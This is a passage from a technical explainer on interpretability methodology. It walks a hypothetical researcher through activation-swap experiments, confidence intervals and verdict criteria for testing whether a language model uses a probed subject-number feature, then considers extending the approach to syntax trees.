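If she also wants to know which direction carries number, she can repeat the swap along a single direction, chosen using separate sentences, and check that this doesn't change more verbs than swapping the whole vector did. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* reports that many kinds of intervention produce activations unlike the model's natural ones, so she should also check that the vectors in the layers after the swap resemble those in ordinary sentences.

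She computes confidence intervals by resampling sentences, because the 40 runs on one sentence aren't independent. With 2,000 sentences, the estimate of 0.80 bits has a 95% interval of about 0.78 to 0.82. But if the sentences come from only 40 templates and all those from one template behave alike, she should resample templates instead, which widens the interval to about 0.68 to 0.92. Ghorbani resampled prompts for the same reason and refitted the readouts separately, because resampling the test data doesn't show how much a probe varies from one training run to the next.

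These intervals assume she fixed the number of sentences in advance. If she keeps checking the results and stops when they look clear, she will be wrong more than 5% of the time. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes evaluating causal claims with "anytime-valid" methods, whose guarantees hold however often the researcher checks.

### Reaching a verdict

The result, 0.80 bits, is 0.20 below the full bit, so the bound isn't tight by her criterion. It is also 0.15 below the probe's score, which would make the bound loose if she could rule out copies elsewhere.

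To check for copies, she repeats the swap at the input, where replacing the noun's vector is the same as changing the word. Suppose the verb now follows the donor in 92% of sentences. In the other 8%, the model doesn't use the subject's number to choose the verb. In another 12%, the verb follows the word but not the layer 4 vector, probably because the first four layers have already copied the number to later words. If the model also reads the noun's vector in those sentences, it could extract up to 0.92 bits, only 0.03 below the probe's score, so the experiment so far doesn't settle the matter.

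One more experiment could settle it. She runs each sentence in that 12% again with the donor's noun, then copies the later words' vectors from that run into the original run. She does this once leaving the noun's own vector unchanged and once replacing it too.

| When does the verb change? | What it means | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Already when only the later words change | The copies decide the verb, and the noun's vector makes no difference while they agree | Loose: 0.80 bits extracted |
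| Only when the noun's vector changes too | The model also reads the noun's vector | Tight: up to 0.92 bits extracted |

With 2,000 sentences, the interval around 0.92 is about 0.91 to 0.93, so this result would meet the criterion for a tight bound. If the results mixed the two outcomes, she might still be unable to reach a conclusion. Any conclusion would apply only to this model, layer and set of sentences.

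### From one bit to a whole tree

This protocol doesn't carry over directly to syntax trees. A researcher can replace a singular noun with a plural one and keep the rest of the sentence, but a sentence with a different tree usually has different words or a different length. Inserting vectors from such a donor sentence would change much more than the syntax.

She could start with sentences that have two possible trees. In "She saw the man with the telescope", "with the telescope" can attach to either "saw" or "man", and an earlier sentence can make one reading clear. Copying the vectors of the same words from one context to the other changes the tree without changing the words. As a control, she would copy vectors from a different context with the same reading. But most links in ordinary sentences have only one sensible value, so ambiguous sentences would be an unusual sample.

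She also couldn't get a total by adding up the results from separate links. Changing one word's parent rules out some parents for other words, because the links must form a tree. She would instead have to measure each link's effect with the previous links held fixed, and average over the ways of fixing them.

The researcher would also need many different outputs that depend on different parts of the tree. A choice between "is" and "are" carries at most one bit, so no experiment on a single verb could show that a model extracts anything near BERT's ceiling of 28 bits. She couldn't tabulate which trees lead to which outputs, because 28 bits correspond to about 268 million equally likely values. She would need a decoder to recover the tree from the outputs, and its score would again tend to be too low.

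For a single attention head, a researcher can avoid swaps by scoring the head's trained attention weights as a tree, using the probe's root vector and decoding rule. The gap is then the difference between two losses. A large gap would show only that the head's weights are a poor parser.

It would be much harder to show that the gap is small for trees than for number, because trees have no equivalent of the one-bit maximum. Even if the head's weights came close to the probe's score, a better-trained probe might score higher and widen the gap again.
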